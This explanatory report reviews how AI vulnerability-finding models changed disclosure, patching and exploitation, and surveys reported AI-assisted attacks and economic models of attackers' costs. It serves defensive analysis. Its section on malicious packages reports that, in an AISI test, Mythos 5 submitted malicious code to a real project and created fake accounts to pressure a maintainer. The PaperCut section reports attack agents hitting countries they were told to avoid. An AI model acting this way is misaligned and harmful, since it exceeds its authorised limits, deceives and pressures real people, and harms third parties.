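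Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 organizations, including eight of Mosk's 13 firms. The total was about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the Mythos Preview announcement. VulnCheck found a 563% increase in disclosures for Google's Chrome browser. The surge was large, but its cause can't be determined from these counts without a comparison group. Epoch AI notes that greater interest in looking for bugs may also have contributed.

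### Whether fixing kept up

To see whether the extra findings slowed repairs, Mosk tracked flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to vendors between October 2025 and June 2026. Glasswing firms took no longer to fix them than before, relative to other vendors, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass fixes from many projects on to their users, also kept up. Their median time to supply a fix for a flaw in a Glasswing firm's software stayed at one day after publication.

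These times include only flaws that someone fixed and published. By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, most of which were still unpublished in May. Mosk's estimate implies only about 2,800 additional disclosures of any severity from the 13 firms in six months, though the two figures don't cover the same organizations. A shortage of people could be delaying fixes for the unpublished flaws without showing up in these times.

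Companies often fix their own servers without publishing a CVE record, so counts of disclosures miss some of the benefit to defenders. By 22 May, Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, had used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them severe. Mosk's data contain no published flaws for Cloudflare in April or May and about one a month from June to September.

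### Where outside researchers went

Many vendors run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for each valid report. These researchers did not get Mythos Preview, but those who worked on Glasswing firms' products now had to compete with security teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 outside people and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024 and compared them by the share of their work that year that was on Glasswing products.

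After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products, relative to researchers who had never worked on them. They reported about 2.4 times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' products and were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month. Mosk concludes that they moved to code where they did not have to compete with the model. If so, some of the benefit of Project Glasswing reached software whose makers had no access to the model.

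The 57% decline was from a low base. It amounts to an average of about one fewer flaw every two years per researcher, among the 981 who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing products. Some of the decline may also have begun earlier. People chosen because they found many flaws in one year tend to find fewer later, and the monthly estimates were already drifting down in 2025.

Established researchers may have been competing with newcomers as well as with the firms' own teams. The number of flaws in Glasswing products reported entirely by people who had no credit in 2024 quadrupled. If those newcomers used public AI tools, they could have found many flaws before the established researchers did. Mosk's data can't separate the two explanations.

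### What attackers did

More disclosures could have helped attackers, who can study each advisory and patch. Mosk uses CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) to date attacks, and gives each flaw the same time to appear in them. The second comparison group in the next table is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Adobe, Intel and Oracle, that were not among the named launch partners. Some of them may have gained access in the June expansion, so that comparison covers only flaws published up to May.

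| Outcome for Glasswing firms' flaws | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share attacked within one month | Fell by 0.92 percentage points, from 1.42% | No significant change |
| Share attacked within three months | No significant change | Fell by 1.24 points, from 1.89% |
| Share attacked by the day of publication | Fell by 0.85 points, from 1.20% | Fell by 0.87 points, from 1.42% |
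| Number attacked within three months | Not estimated | No significant change |
| Share with public exploit code within three months | No significant change | No significant change |
| Average EPSS score | No significant change | No significant change |

In the first row, the share of flaws attacked within a month fell by about two thirds. A share can fall because fewer flaws are attacked or because more are disclosed, so this drop alone doesn't establish a large gain in safety. The number of flaws attacked within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month for all the Glasswing firms together.

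Suppose the firms publish 350 flaws a month and attackers use 6.5 of them, or 1.9%. Disclosures then rise by two thirds, to 583, while attackers still use 6.5. This dilution cuts the share by 40%, to 1.1%, although users face as many attacked flaws as before.

Mosk estimates that the three-month share fell by about two thirds, not 40%. But the estimate is imprecise, and the fall could be as small as 13%, so dilution may explain all of it. Dilution was stronger in the comparison with Chinese firms, which runs into the summer. If disclosures triple and attacks stay constant, the share falls by two thirds.

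It is still good news that the number of attacked flaws stayed constant. Disclosures rose by two thirds, so there would have been about 11 attacked flaws a month instead of 6.5 if attackers had used the additional flaws as often as the earlier ones, but Mosk finds no sign that they did.

However, the comparison includes only two months after the launch, April and May, or about 13 attacked flaws at 6.5 a month. The estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of almost 40%. Extra disclosures might cause more attacks that begin after disclosure, and the number of those attacks could have almost tripled without the study detecting it.

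The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, about as much as the number disclosed. Average EPSS scores stayed the same, so the additional flaws looked as likely to be attacked as earlier ones, although scores soon after publication depend mainly on a flaw's characteristics. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws with the highest expected return. If so, publishing more flaws gives them more choice but does not let them carry out more attacks. AI could change this by increasing their capacity.

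### Why fewer attacks per flaw is not proof of prevention

Mosk's results fit the hope behind Project Glasswing, that defenders would remove flaws before attackers found them. A fall in the number of zero-days in the firms' products would prove that this is happening, but so far that number has not changed significantly from about four a month. Only the zero-day share has fallen, by 60 to 70%.

The zero-day share was bound to fall once firms scanned more code. Companies often learn of a zero-day because someone notices an attack, whereas a flaw that an AI system finds by reading code is usually not under attack. If a group of firms publishes 300 flaws a month, four of them zero-days, and scanning adds another 300 that nobody is attacking, the zero-day share halves even though all four attacks still happen.

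Any preventive effect would also take time to appear, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. Even a real decline would be hard to see at first. At four a month, the firms would expect 24 zero-days in six months, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 14 to 34, so a fall of a quarter, to 18, would look like ordinary variation.

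### Problems with the comparison groups

Chinese firms are a poor comparison for attacks because researchers recorded so few on their products. Mosk's data on three-month attacks includes eight attacked flaws for the Chinese firms and 59 for the Glasswing firms. Researchers also detect attacks on Chinese products later. For flaws published up to March 2026, the median first evidence of an attack came 175 days after publication for Chinese products and on the day of publication for Glasswing products. Many of the attacked Chinese products are routers and cameras. CISA, which focuses on US government networks, listed only 6% of the attacked flaws in Chinese products.

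Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a delay that applies equally to flaws before and after the launch. The result is still uncertain because there are only eight cases, and two or three late detections would noticeably change it.

Attacks on the 26 large non-Chinese firms come to light about as quickly as attacks on the Glasswing firms, so these 26 firms should be a better comparison. Mosk treats them as having no access to Mythos Preview before June, but at least six had it. Two of the six are Cloudflare and Oracle, which disclosed its access when it announced a change to its security updates for May. The other four are banks. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026) reported on 10 April that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing the model. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) named the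 same four in a letter to their chief executives on 8 June.

The banks hardly affect the disclosure results because they published no flaws in the period. Oracle affects them more because it is one of the largest publishers in the group. In May, it also began releasing critical fixes monthly instead of quarterly, which would have brought some disclosures forward. Both changes would make the comparison firms' disclosures grow faster and the effect of Project Glasswing look smaller.

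That may be one reason why Mosk finds an increase of only 40% relative to these firms, compared with 120% relative to Chinese firms. Another is that the 40% covers only April and May, before the largest increases. From June, only the comparison with Chinese firms remains. It no longer measures the effect of Mythos Preview alone, because some firms outside China had moved to newer Anthropic models, and from August Chinese firms could use GLM 5.3.

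### Disclosure rules and the small number of firms

Chinese law could also distort the comparison. Since September 2021, vendors in China have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If the authorities had started holding back more flaws in April 2026, the Glasswing firms' growth would look too large. Rules applied the same way throughout would not bias the result.

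Mosk finds no sign that the Chinese authorities withheld flaws. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46. Independent issuers, who do not need a vendor's permission, published about the same share of all flaws in Chinese products as before, and more outside researchers received credit for finding them. These findings cannot rule out that the authorities withheld flaws that never reached a public database.

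With only 13 firms, one unusual firm could have produced the result. Mosk therefore estimates the effect for each firm separately and tests the average of the 13 estimates. The increase in disclosures passes this test, with a plausible range of about 40% to 240%. Leaving out Google lowers the estimate the most, but disclosures still double. Mosk is more cautious about the attack results and calls the decline in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established".

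The early access in March probably makes the main estimate slightly too low. Mosk counts March as a month without access for the launch partners, although disclosures by the Glasswing firms nearly doubled that month. This raises the starting level and makes the later increase look smaller.

The study also stops when the vendor releases a fix, because CVE records do not show who installed it. An attack on an unpatched machine more than three months after disclosure would not appear in Mosk's results.

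## Reported cases of attackers using AI on software flaws

Attackers have used AI agents to break into hundreds of organizations through software flaws. The best-documented campaign took place in August and September 2026 and compromised at least 440 print-management servers. The evidence in other well-known cases is weaker. In some, AI probably helped write an exploit that may never have reached a victim. In others, a defender's AI system found the flaw, and nobody knows what tools the attackers used.

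Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities don't record attackers' tools, so most of what outsiders know about attackers' use of AI comes from incident reports by security firms and AI companies.

| Date | Case | Evidence that attackers used AI | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported November 2025 | Espionage campaign using Claude | Strong, from the records of the model's developer | Intrusions at a small number of targets |
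| February 2026 | BeyondTrust flaw | None | Stolen data and malware on customers' systems |
| Reported May 2026 | Criminal zero-day | Strong for writing the exploit, weaker for finding the flaw | None known |
| 31 August to 2 September 2026 | PaperCut campaign | Strong, from two security firms | 440 servers at 395 identified organizations |
| October 2026 | PHP flaws | None | Attempted attacks, and hundreds of websites taken offline |
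| Reported November 2026 | Tool that turns patches into exploits | Strong for the tool, weaker for its effect on victims | Stolen data, possibly taken by other means |

### Cases up to May 2026

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that spies had used its model Claude against large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the spies succeeded in only a small number of cases. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. The company could see how the accounts used Claude, so the evidence of AI use is strong, although outsiders can't check those records. Intrusions can also rely on stolen passwords, so not every success necessarily involved a software flaw.

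In September 2026, Google suggested that attackers may be using AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws. Its example was CVE-2026-1731, the BeyondTrust flaw that Hacktron AI's agent had found. Six groups attacked it within a week of its disclosure, the first within four days. Greig reports that the groups stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

None of this shows that the attackers used AI. Several groups can exploit the same flaw within a week by sharing or buying an exploit, or by each writing their own by hand. Four days has also been an ordinary interval in every year since 2022.

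Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. The exploit bypassed the second step of the login but required a valid user name and password. Google told the vendor, which released a patch.

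Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code contained textbook formatting, tutorial-style explanations, and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw first and then asked a model for the exploit. Google also points out that the flaw was a logic error, which language models recognize better than older automated tools do, though people find such errors too.

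It's also unclear what stopped the attack. Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the attackers' errors probably also interfered with it. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* credits Google's AI agent Big Sleep with finding the flaw before the attack, but Google says it found the flaw by analysing exploits linked to the criminals' campaign.

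Google also saw APT45, a North Korean state-backed group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI model to analyse known flaws and test exploits. This doesn't show whether any of the exploits were used against a victim.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that organizations use to manage and charge for printing. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* that in late August the company confirmed attacks on two flaws and released emergency patches. It published its advisory on 27 August. GreyNoise, a firm that observes attacks through a network of sensors, says that four days later an attacker who probably speaks Russian began using AI agents to work on the same flaws.

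The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in just under four hours. The next morning, hundreds of agents started the main campaign and broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions on their own strongest models did not affect the attack.

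The evidence of AI use is stronger than in the May case because it doesn't depend on the style of the code. GreyNoise reconstructed the attacker's work minute by minute. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files on the attacker's exposed systems that read like an AI agent's working notes, listing completed tasks, obstacles and ideas for what to try next.

A person still directed the campaign, and at one point the system asked for permission to continue. But the agents didn't always follow instructions. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, yet GreyNoise's figures include 20 compromised servers in eight of those countries.

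The agents took passwords or other credentials from 280 of the 440 servers, but gained full control of the Windows network at 12 organizations. The attacker had not followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise last looked, so these figures don't show how often attempts to gain full control failed. GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to others. Almost half of the compromised servers belonged to schools and other educational institutions, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base rather than deliberate targeting.

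AI's benefit is clearer in the preparation for the attack, when the attacker developed exploits, tested them and broke into a first victim in one afternoon. AI was probably not essential to the speed of the main attack, because an ordinary program can try a working exploit on hundreds of servers in an hour. Defenders can develop exploits at a similar speed. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that security researchers used language models to produce working PaperCut exploits within a day of disclosure.

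The campaign also shows how AI could do harm without shortening time-to-exploit. Other attackers had used the flaws before the patch, so time-to-exploit was already negative when the AI agents started. It stayed the same even though there were hundreds more victims.

### A tool that turns patches into exploits

In November 2026, Google reported finding an attack tool on a server left exposed to the internet. Riley explains that the tool used several AI models to study security patches for popular web applications, write exploits for the flaws those patches fixed, and run the exploits without human approval. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets.

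The tool's design leaves little doubt that it used AI, but it is unclear how much of the harm it caused. The server also held data stolen from victims, but some or all of it could have come from conventional attacks, such as password guessing, because the server contained programs for those too. The operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

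Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on patched flaws (n-days) than to look for zero-days, because a patch gives the model a limited amount of material to study. That would fit the increase in n-days in Google's 2026 counts. It would also make it riskier to install patches slowly, since attackers can use this method only after a patch is public, and sites that have already installed the patch are safe from the resulting exploit.

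### When a rumour is enough

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that AI agents could locate an exploitable flaw before its patch was public "just by knowing roughly what it was about". *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes this account and a comment by the programmer Simon Willison, who concludes that open-source projects need a new process for handling such flaws.

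A rumour helps because it reduces the amount of code to search. Suppose a program has 200 parts and an AI system can examine each one for $50. A full search costs $10,000, but a rumour that narrows the search to two parts cuts the cost to $100. The finder also knows there is a flaw to find, so it makes sense to keep going after a failed attempt.

Madhavapeddy is an expert who was testing the method, so the result doesn't show that criminals have done the same. Someone who knows open-source software well may get more from a vague hint than an outsider. To measure how much a rumour helps, researchers would have to give several AI systems the same hints about many flaws and count the failures as well as the successes.

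### The PHP collision

Several parties found the PHP flaws of October 2026, which made it harder to maintain the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before a fix. Lbath and colleagues count three parties that reported the same flaw within six weeks. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, says that a report from the security firm Calif led to the fix, and that OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the vulnerabilities while auditing PHP.

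| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A security audit points to one of the two flaws, but PHP does not fix it |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif reports both flaws |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit them |
| 19 October | Rumours appear on social media |
| 20 October | People share supposed exploits; the PHP Foundation finds none that work |
| 21 October | The software distributor Chainguard ships the fix early; PHP then releases its patches |

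Based on the older estimate of how often others rediscover a flaw, the chance that someone else would find this one during these 71 days would have been about 1%. But PHP is so widely used that many teams had reason to examine it with similar AI systems at the same time, so this one rediscovery can't establish a new rate for software in general.

According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded the first reported attack on the PHP flaws four days before the patches. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies also saw attempts before the patches came out. If Amazon's record is right, someone knew about the flaws two days before the public rumours, and may have found them independently or heard about them privately. These records show attempts rather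 than successful break-ins, and they don't show whether the attackers used AI.

*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the PHP flaws leaked a day before their planned disclosure. Calif had accidentally published a video of its exploit, and copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The PHP Foundation moved the release forward by a day but could not publish immediately because people were still packaging the fix. On the day of the release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

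Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, covers the dispute that followed. Chainguard received the patch in advance so that it could prepare, but gave it to its own users before everyone else could install it. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploitation justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up.

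The disagreement matters because the effect of an early release depends on whether attackers already have a working exploit, and nobody involved could be sure whether they did. If they do, releasing the fix protects some users and attackers learn little from it. If they don't, they can study the fix and attack everyone who is still waiting for it.

### Changes to embargoes

The PHP Foundation promised dozens of internal changes after the release. In the most relevant one, the foundation says its leadership would now hear much sooner about flaws whose repair requires a difficult choice. In 2024 the security team could not agree on how to fix one such flaw, because the options risked breaking existing programs or required changes to many third-party extensions. Nobody had yet shown that the flaw let attackers run code, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work. The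 delay lasted far longer than the embargo.

A shorter embargo alone would not have solved the problem. Under the 30-day limit that Anthropic will introduce in 2027 for severe flaws, the details would have been due for publication on 10 September, almost six weeks before the patches came out. The deadline might have made PHP's security team work faster, but fixing the flaws had been its top priority since 11 August.

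Madhavapeddy's proposals aim to give attackers fewer clues and less time to use them. A reader's summary on Schneier's blog lists three:

- **Private development.** Maintainers would prepare security fixes out of public view. This removes the clues in public code changes, but fewer people can check the fix.
- **Continuous shipping.** Projects would release fixes as they become ready instead of saving them for a scheduled date. Distributors and users would have less time to prepare, and would have to update more often.
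- **Virtual patching.** Companies that carry traffic to websites would block attacks on a flaw before the site's owner installs the fix. This can't help systems that don't use such a service.

In the PaperCut case, Cloudflare's filter stopped at least one attempted break-in, which is some evidence for the last idea. But the company that writes the filter has to know about the flaw first, which adds another party to the embargo.

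Each additional party that knows about a flaw increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten parties and 39% with fifty. Sharing a patch early with many distributors gives more users a fix on the first day, but makes a leak before then more likely.

The Linux kernel project and curl avoid this problem for some reports by treating them as public from the start, but this lets attackers learn about flaws that have no fix.

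### Malicious packages

In a supply-chain attack on open-source software, the attacker adds harmful code to a component and waits for other people to install it, as happened with chalk and XZ Utils. These attacks don't use accidental flaws, so fixing flaws faster doesn't stop them.

A group called TeamPCP compromised several popular open-source projects in March 2026, including LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to different AI models. The Next Web reports that the attackers stole access keys and made money from them by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. AI software was the target, but Google's account doesn't establish that TeamPCP used AI to carry out the attack. News coverage nonetheless often groups this case with AI-enabled attacks.

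Better evidence that an AI agent can attempt such an attack comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, AISI gave agents internet access while testing how well they could attack a simulated network. Darktrace (2026) reports that the agents used deception and supply-chain compromise against real targets without being explicitly told to. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (October 2026) found that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. The model's cyber safeguards were switched off during the test, and the incident does not show whether criminals are using AI in this way.

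### What case reports can establish

The well-documented PaperCut case proves that AI-run attacks on software flaws happen outside laboratories. But a handful of cases can't show how common they are, because nobody knows what share of such attacks investigators recognize.

Suppose investigators identify 10 AI-assisted attacks in a year. If they recognize half of all such attacks, the true total is 20, but if they recognize one in 50, it is 500. A rise to 30 identified cases the next year could mean that attacks tripled or that investigators got better at recognizing them.

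The known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. The PaperCut attacker and the operator of the patch-analysing tool left systems exposed, and the criminals in the May case left obvious signs of AI in their code. Riley notes that attacks run by unrestricted AI agents leave a conspicuous trail, which makes them easier to detect for now. An attacker who cleans up the code and secures the server may look no different from one who didn't use AI.

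AI companies have a clearer view, but only of the models they run themselves. Google said it didn't believe the criminals in the May case had used Gemini, but it did not name the model they had used. As attackers move to open-weight models, AI companies' records will cover less of the attackers' activity.

Signs of AI in an exploit will also become less informative about how much AI helped the attacker. Many programmers now let AI write ordinary code, and attackers presumably do too. An exploit can contain AI-written code even if a person found the flaw, planned the attack and would have succeeded almost as quickly without AI.

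Most of the organizations that publish these cases sell related products or services. GreyNoise sells data about attackers, Google sells threat intelligence, and Darktrace uses the AISI incident to argue for the kind of detection it sells. This gives them a reason to publicize attacks that involve AI over equally damaging ones that don't. Their observations can still be true, and two firms published evidence on PaperCut. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, believes there are probably "many more" AI-developed zero-days for every one that Google can trace. This is a plausible judgement, but no published count supports it.

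To estimate how often attackers use AI, investigators would have to check a representative sample of intrusions, including ones that seem ordinary, for the same evidence. They would also have to record the cases with too little evidence to decide. Mandiant's review of its 2025 investigations comes closest to this, but it predates the PaperCut campaign.

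## How cheaper target selection changes attackers' returns

Attackers have never used most disclosed flaws, because an attack has to bring in more than it costs, including the cost of finding out which flaws and victims are worth the effort. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites research in which attackers on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. AI lowers several of attackers' costs, but economic models disagree about how many more attacks will follow, partly because some costs may hardly fall.

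### Why attackers reuse old exploits

Allodi and colleagues model mass attackers, who want many victims and don't care who they are, rather than spies pursuing a few chosen targets. Building a new exploit takes a lot of work up front, while running an existing one takes little. A mass attacker therefore keeps using an exploit until so many people have patched that it no longer brings in enough.

If *N* machines exist, a share *θ* of them has the flaw, and owners patch at rate *λ*, then *N* × *θ* × e^(−*λt*) machines are still open to the exploit after time *t*. A new exploit adds income only from machines the attacker's existing exploit can't reach. A second flaw in the same version of a program therefore adds no income at first, since the attacker can already break into the machines running that version.

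Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 to build and each newly reachable machine brings in $10. The attacker needs 5,000 new machines to break even, so a flaw that adds only 3,000 stays unused. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the attacker breaks even at 500 machines, and the same flaw yields a $25,000 profit.

The model predicts that mass attackers use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and wait at least 100 to 400 days before replacing an exploit. To test this, Allodi and colleagues used records from the security firm Symantec, collected in July 2013, of attacks on more than a million computers. They paired earlier and later attacks on similar computers and checked whether both used the same flaw. Pairs that did were the most common in all four kinds of software they examined. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. Allodi and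 Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had earlier estimated that attackers replace an exploit after about two years.

In one exception that is especially relevant to AI, attackers made heavy use of two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer. The published exploit for one flaw was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to build. This suggests that attackers do use additional flaws when the exploits take so little work, though it is only one pair.

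The model explains only about 10% of the variation in how many machines attackers hit. The same pattern could arise if very few people were able to write exploits, although Allodi and colleagues think the competitive criminal market for exploits makes that unlikely. Symantec's records contain only attacks that its software recognized, which probably makes reuse look more common than it was.

Attackers can reuse an exploit for years even though the median time from disclosure to attack in recent data is a few days. That median covers the few flaws that attackers took up quickly, while the model concerns how long attackers then keep using an exploit and how many flaws they ignore.

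### Which costs AI lowers

Building an exploit costs the same whether a program has a thousand users or a million, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI lowers this cost enough to make the "long tail" of small and poorly maintained programs worth attacking. Later tests such as ExploitGym support the claim about lower costs, but they don't show that attackers have moved to obscure software.

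When exploits are easy to build, defenders also gain less from fixing a flaw that attackers already use. Under the work-averse model, the fix makes a hard-to-build exploit useless, and the attacker may need months to recover. If a replacement takes a day, the attacker loses almost nothing as long as the program has another usable flaw. Allodi and colleagues suggest that blocking the one exploited flaw may protect a system better than updating everything, but that advice depends on exploits being hard to build. As the effort required approaches zero, their model becomes the older assumption that attackers will use any flaw they can.

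Attackers pay to assess every potential victim, including those not worth attacking. If assessing one candidate costs *s* and a share *q* of candidates is worth attacking, finding each suitable victim costs *s*/*q* on average. At $50 per candidate and a share of 1%, that is $5,000, so a victim who would bring in $2,000 isn't worth looking for. At $5 per candidate, the search costs $500 and the same victim leaves $1,500 after search costs, even though neither the victim's security nor the amount an attacker can take has changed.

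### Do slow organizations lose their protection?

Murphy and Stone call organizations with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge organizations." They argue that many of these organizations escaped serious attacks because nobody with the necessary skills found them worth the time. Most steps of an attack needed a person, trained people were scarce, and some of them preferred a legal software job to the risk of arrest. AI can do more of the work, help less skilled people carry out attacks, and leave investigators fewer clues about who is responsible.

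Such organizations usually increase security spending only after an attack. Murphy and Stone expect this approach to fail if attacks spread to many of them at once, because they would all compete for the same few specialists. Replacing old systems can also take years, and attacks would continue during that time.

This argument limits a more hopeful result from Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 model, which Murphy and Stone discuss. In that model, extra investment by both sides favours attackers at first. At high levels it favours defenders, because a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws and a defender can eventually find them all. Organizations that barely invest never reach the level at which investment favours defenders.

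One objection is that attackers already hold back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't predict the damage they will do. The group blamed for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, later said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

Their evidence shows that many organizations have weak defences, but not that low profits for attackers protected them. Some may have escaped attack by luck, or been attacked without anyone noticing. Attackers' profits are also a poor measure of the harm from an attack. The WannaCry malware of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

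The PaperCut campaign of 2026, which hit many schools, fits the prediction better. But schools are typical PaperCut customers, so the attacker may not have deliberately chosen small victims.

### Why cheaper discovery may add few attacks

Pesoli and colleagues doubt that cheaper discovery increases attacks proportionally, because attackers have other ways in. They cite Verizon's 2025 report, in which 20% of breaches began with a software flaw, 22% with misused passwords or other credentials, and 16% with phishing. Mandiant's figures for the same year, from a different set of incidents, were 33%, 16% and 14%. An attacker who can buy a working password doesn't need a new flaw, and an old flaw the victim never patched may work just as well.

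Suppose breaking in costs $500 per victim with stolen passwords and $2,000 with a software flaw. If AI cuts the cost of using a flaw to $1,000, attackers still choose passwords. If that cost falls to $400, they switch, but save only $100 per victim. The use of flaws could therefore rise abruptly while the total number of break-ins grows only a little.

This reasoning assumes that both methods reach the same victims. When attackers have no stolen password for a victim, a cheaper exploit can make that victim profitable to attack, as Murphy and Stone expect. AI can also make phishing cheaper, which would increase attacks even if attackers' use of flaws stayed the same.

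Buyers of the most expensive exploits pay for reliable, secret and exclusive access, which often requires several flaws that work together. Pesoli and colleagues report that the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024. Making single flaws cheaper to find doesn't reduce these prices in proportion, because finding a flaw is only part of what buyers pay for. Public breach data misses many attacks that use such exploits, so the small number of visible zero-days is weak evidence that they matter little.

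### Estimating the added risk step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to quantify these effects in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They model nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. For each, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps, such as getting into the network and moving through it, and estimate how likely each step is to work if the previous one did.

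The team first estimated the risk without useful AI. It then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two security benchmarks. Nine security experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and revised their answers after a discussion. For all nine scenarios, the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five invented experts. A simulation combined the answers, including each expert's stated uncertainty, into a range of possible yearly losses.

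In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in October 2025 increased the estimated harm. More ransomware groups targeted small businesses, while the number targeting large companies hardly changed, which agrees with Murphy and Stone. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the change in risk.

The experts described limits that might keep attempts from multiplying freely. People still have to check what the AI produces, and more attacks mean more chances of detection. A newcomer to ransomware may find it harder to join an established group than to learn the technical work, and victims take threats from a known group more seriously. After a break-in, someone usually has to negotiate the payment, which depends on what the victim can afford and whether company policy allows it. The experts disagreed about how much AI would help with negotiation.

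The work of extorting victims can limit the harm from additional break-ins. Suppose 100 groups each attempt 20 break-ins a year and 5% succeed, giving 100 break-ins. AI then doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 7.5%, giving 300 break-ins, or three per group. If each group has only enough people to extort two victims a year, break-ins triple but the number of extorted victims only doubles. Automating the negotiation would remove that limit.

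The estimates are very uncertain. Human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups largely agreed on the chance that each step would succeed, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In two scenarios the estimated harm fell with AI, partly because Claude gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI.

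Murray and colleagues also leave out how defenders would respond, and they advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The disagreement still shows that experts can judge the technical steps much better than they can judge how many people will start attacking, which is what cheaper target selection would change.

### A queue of flaws and attackers

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) presents a mathematical model in which attackers gather around each unpatched flaw while it waits for repair. New flaws appear at a steady average rate. The defender finds each one after a random delay and adds it to a queue, and a single team patches the flaws in the order they were found. Some attackers arrive independently, and each active attacker attracts others. Each attacker exploits the flaw once, after a random delay, and then leaves.

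The outcome depends on three rates:

- **Net attacker growth** is the rate at which each active attacker attracts others, minus the rate at which attackers finish and leave.
- **Discovery** is the rate at which the defender finds each existing flaw.
- **Spare patching capacity** is the number of flaws the team can patch per unit of time, minus the number of new flaws that appear.

The expected number of attacks per flaw is finite only if net attacker growth is slower than both discovery and spare patching capacity. Otherwise, a few flaws that stay unpatched for unusually long attract so many attackers that the average becomes infinite. Real attackers would run out of victims first, so the infinite average is only a sign of rapid growth. This runaway growth doesn't occur in a second version of the model, in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw.

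Faster exploitation can reduce the number of attacks in both versions. An attacker who finishes sooner leaves sooner and has less time to attract others. When each attacker attracts many others, this can outweigh the direct effect of faster attacks. This result depends on attackers leaving after one attack. But in Symantec's records, attackers reused the same exploits for years, and in the PaperCut campaign, one attacker used the same flaws on hundreds of servers.

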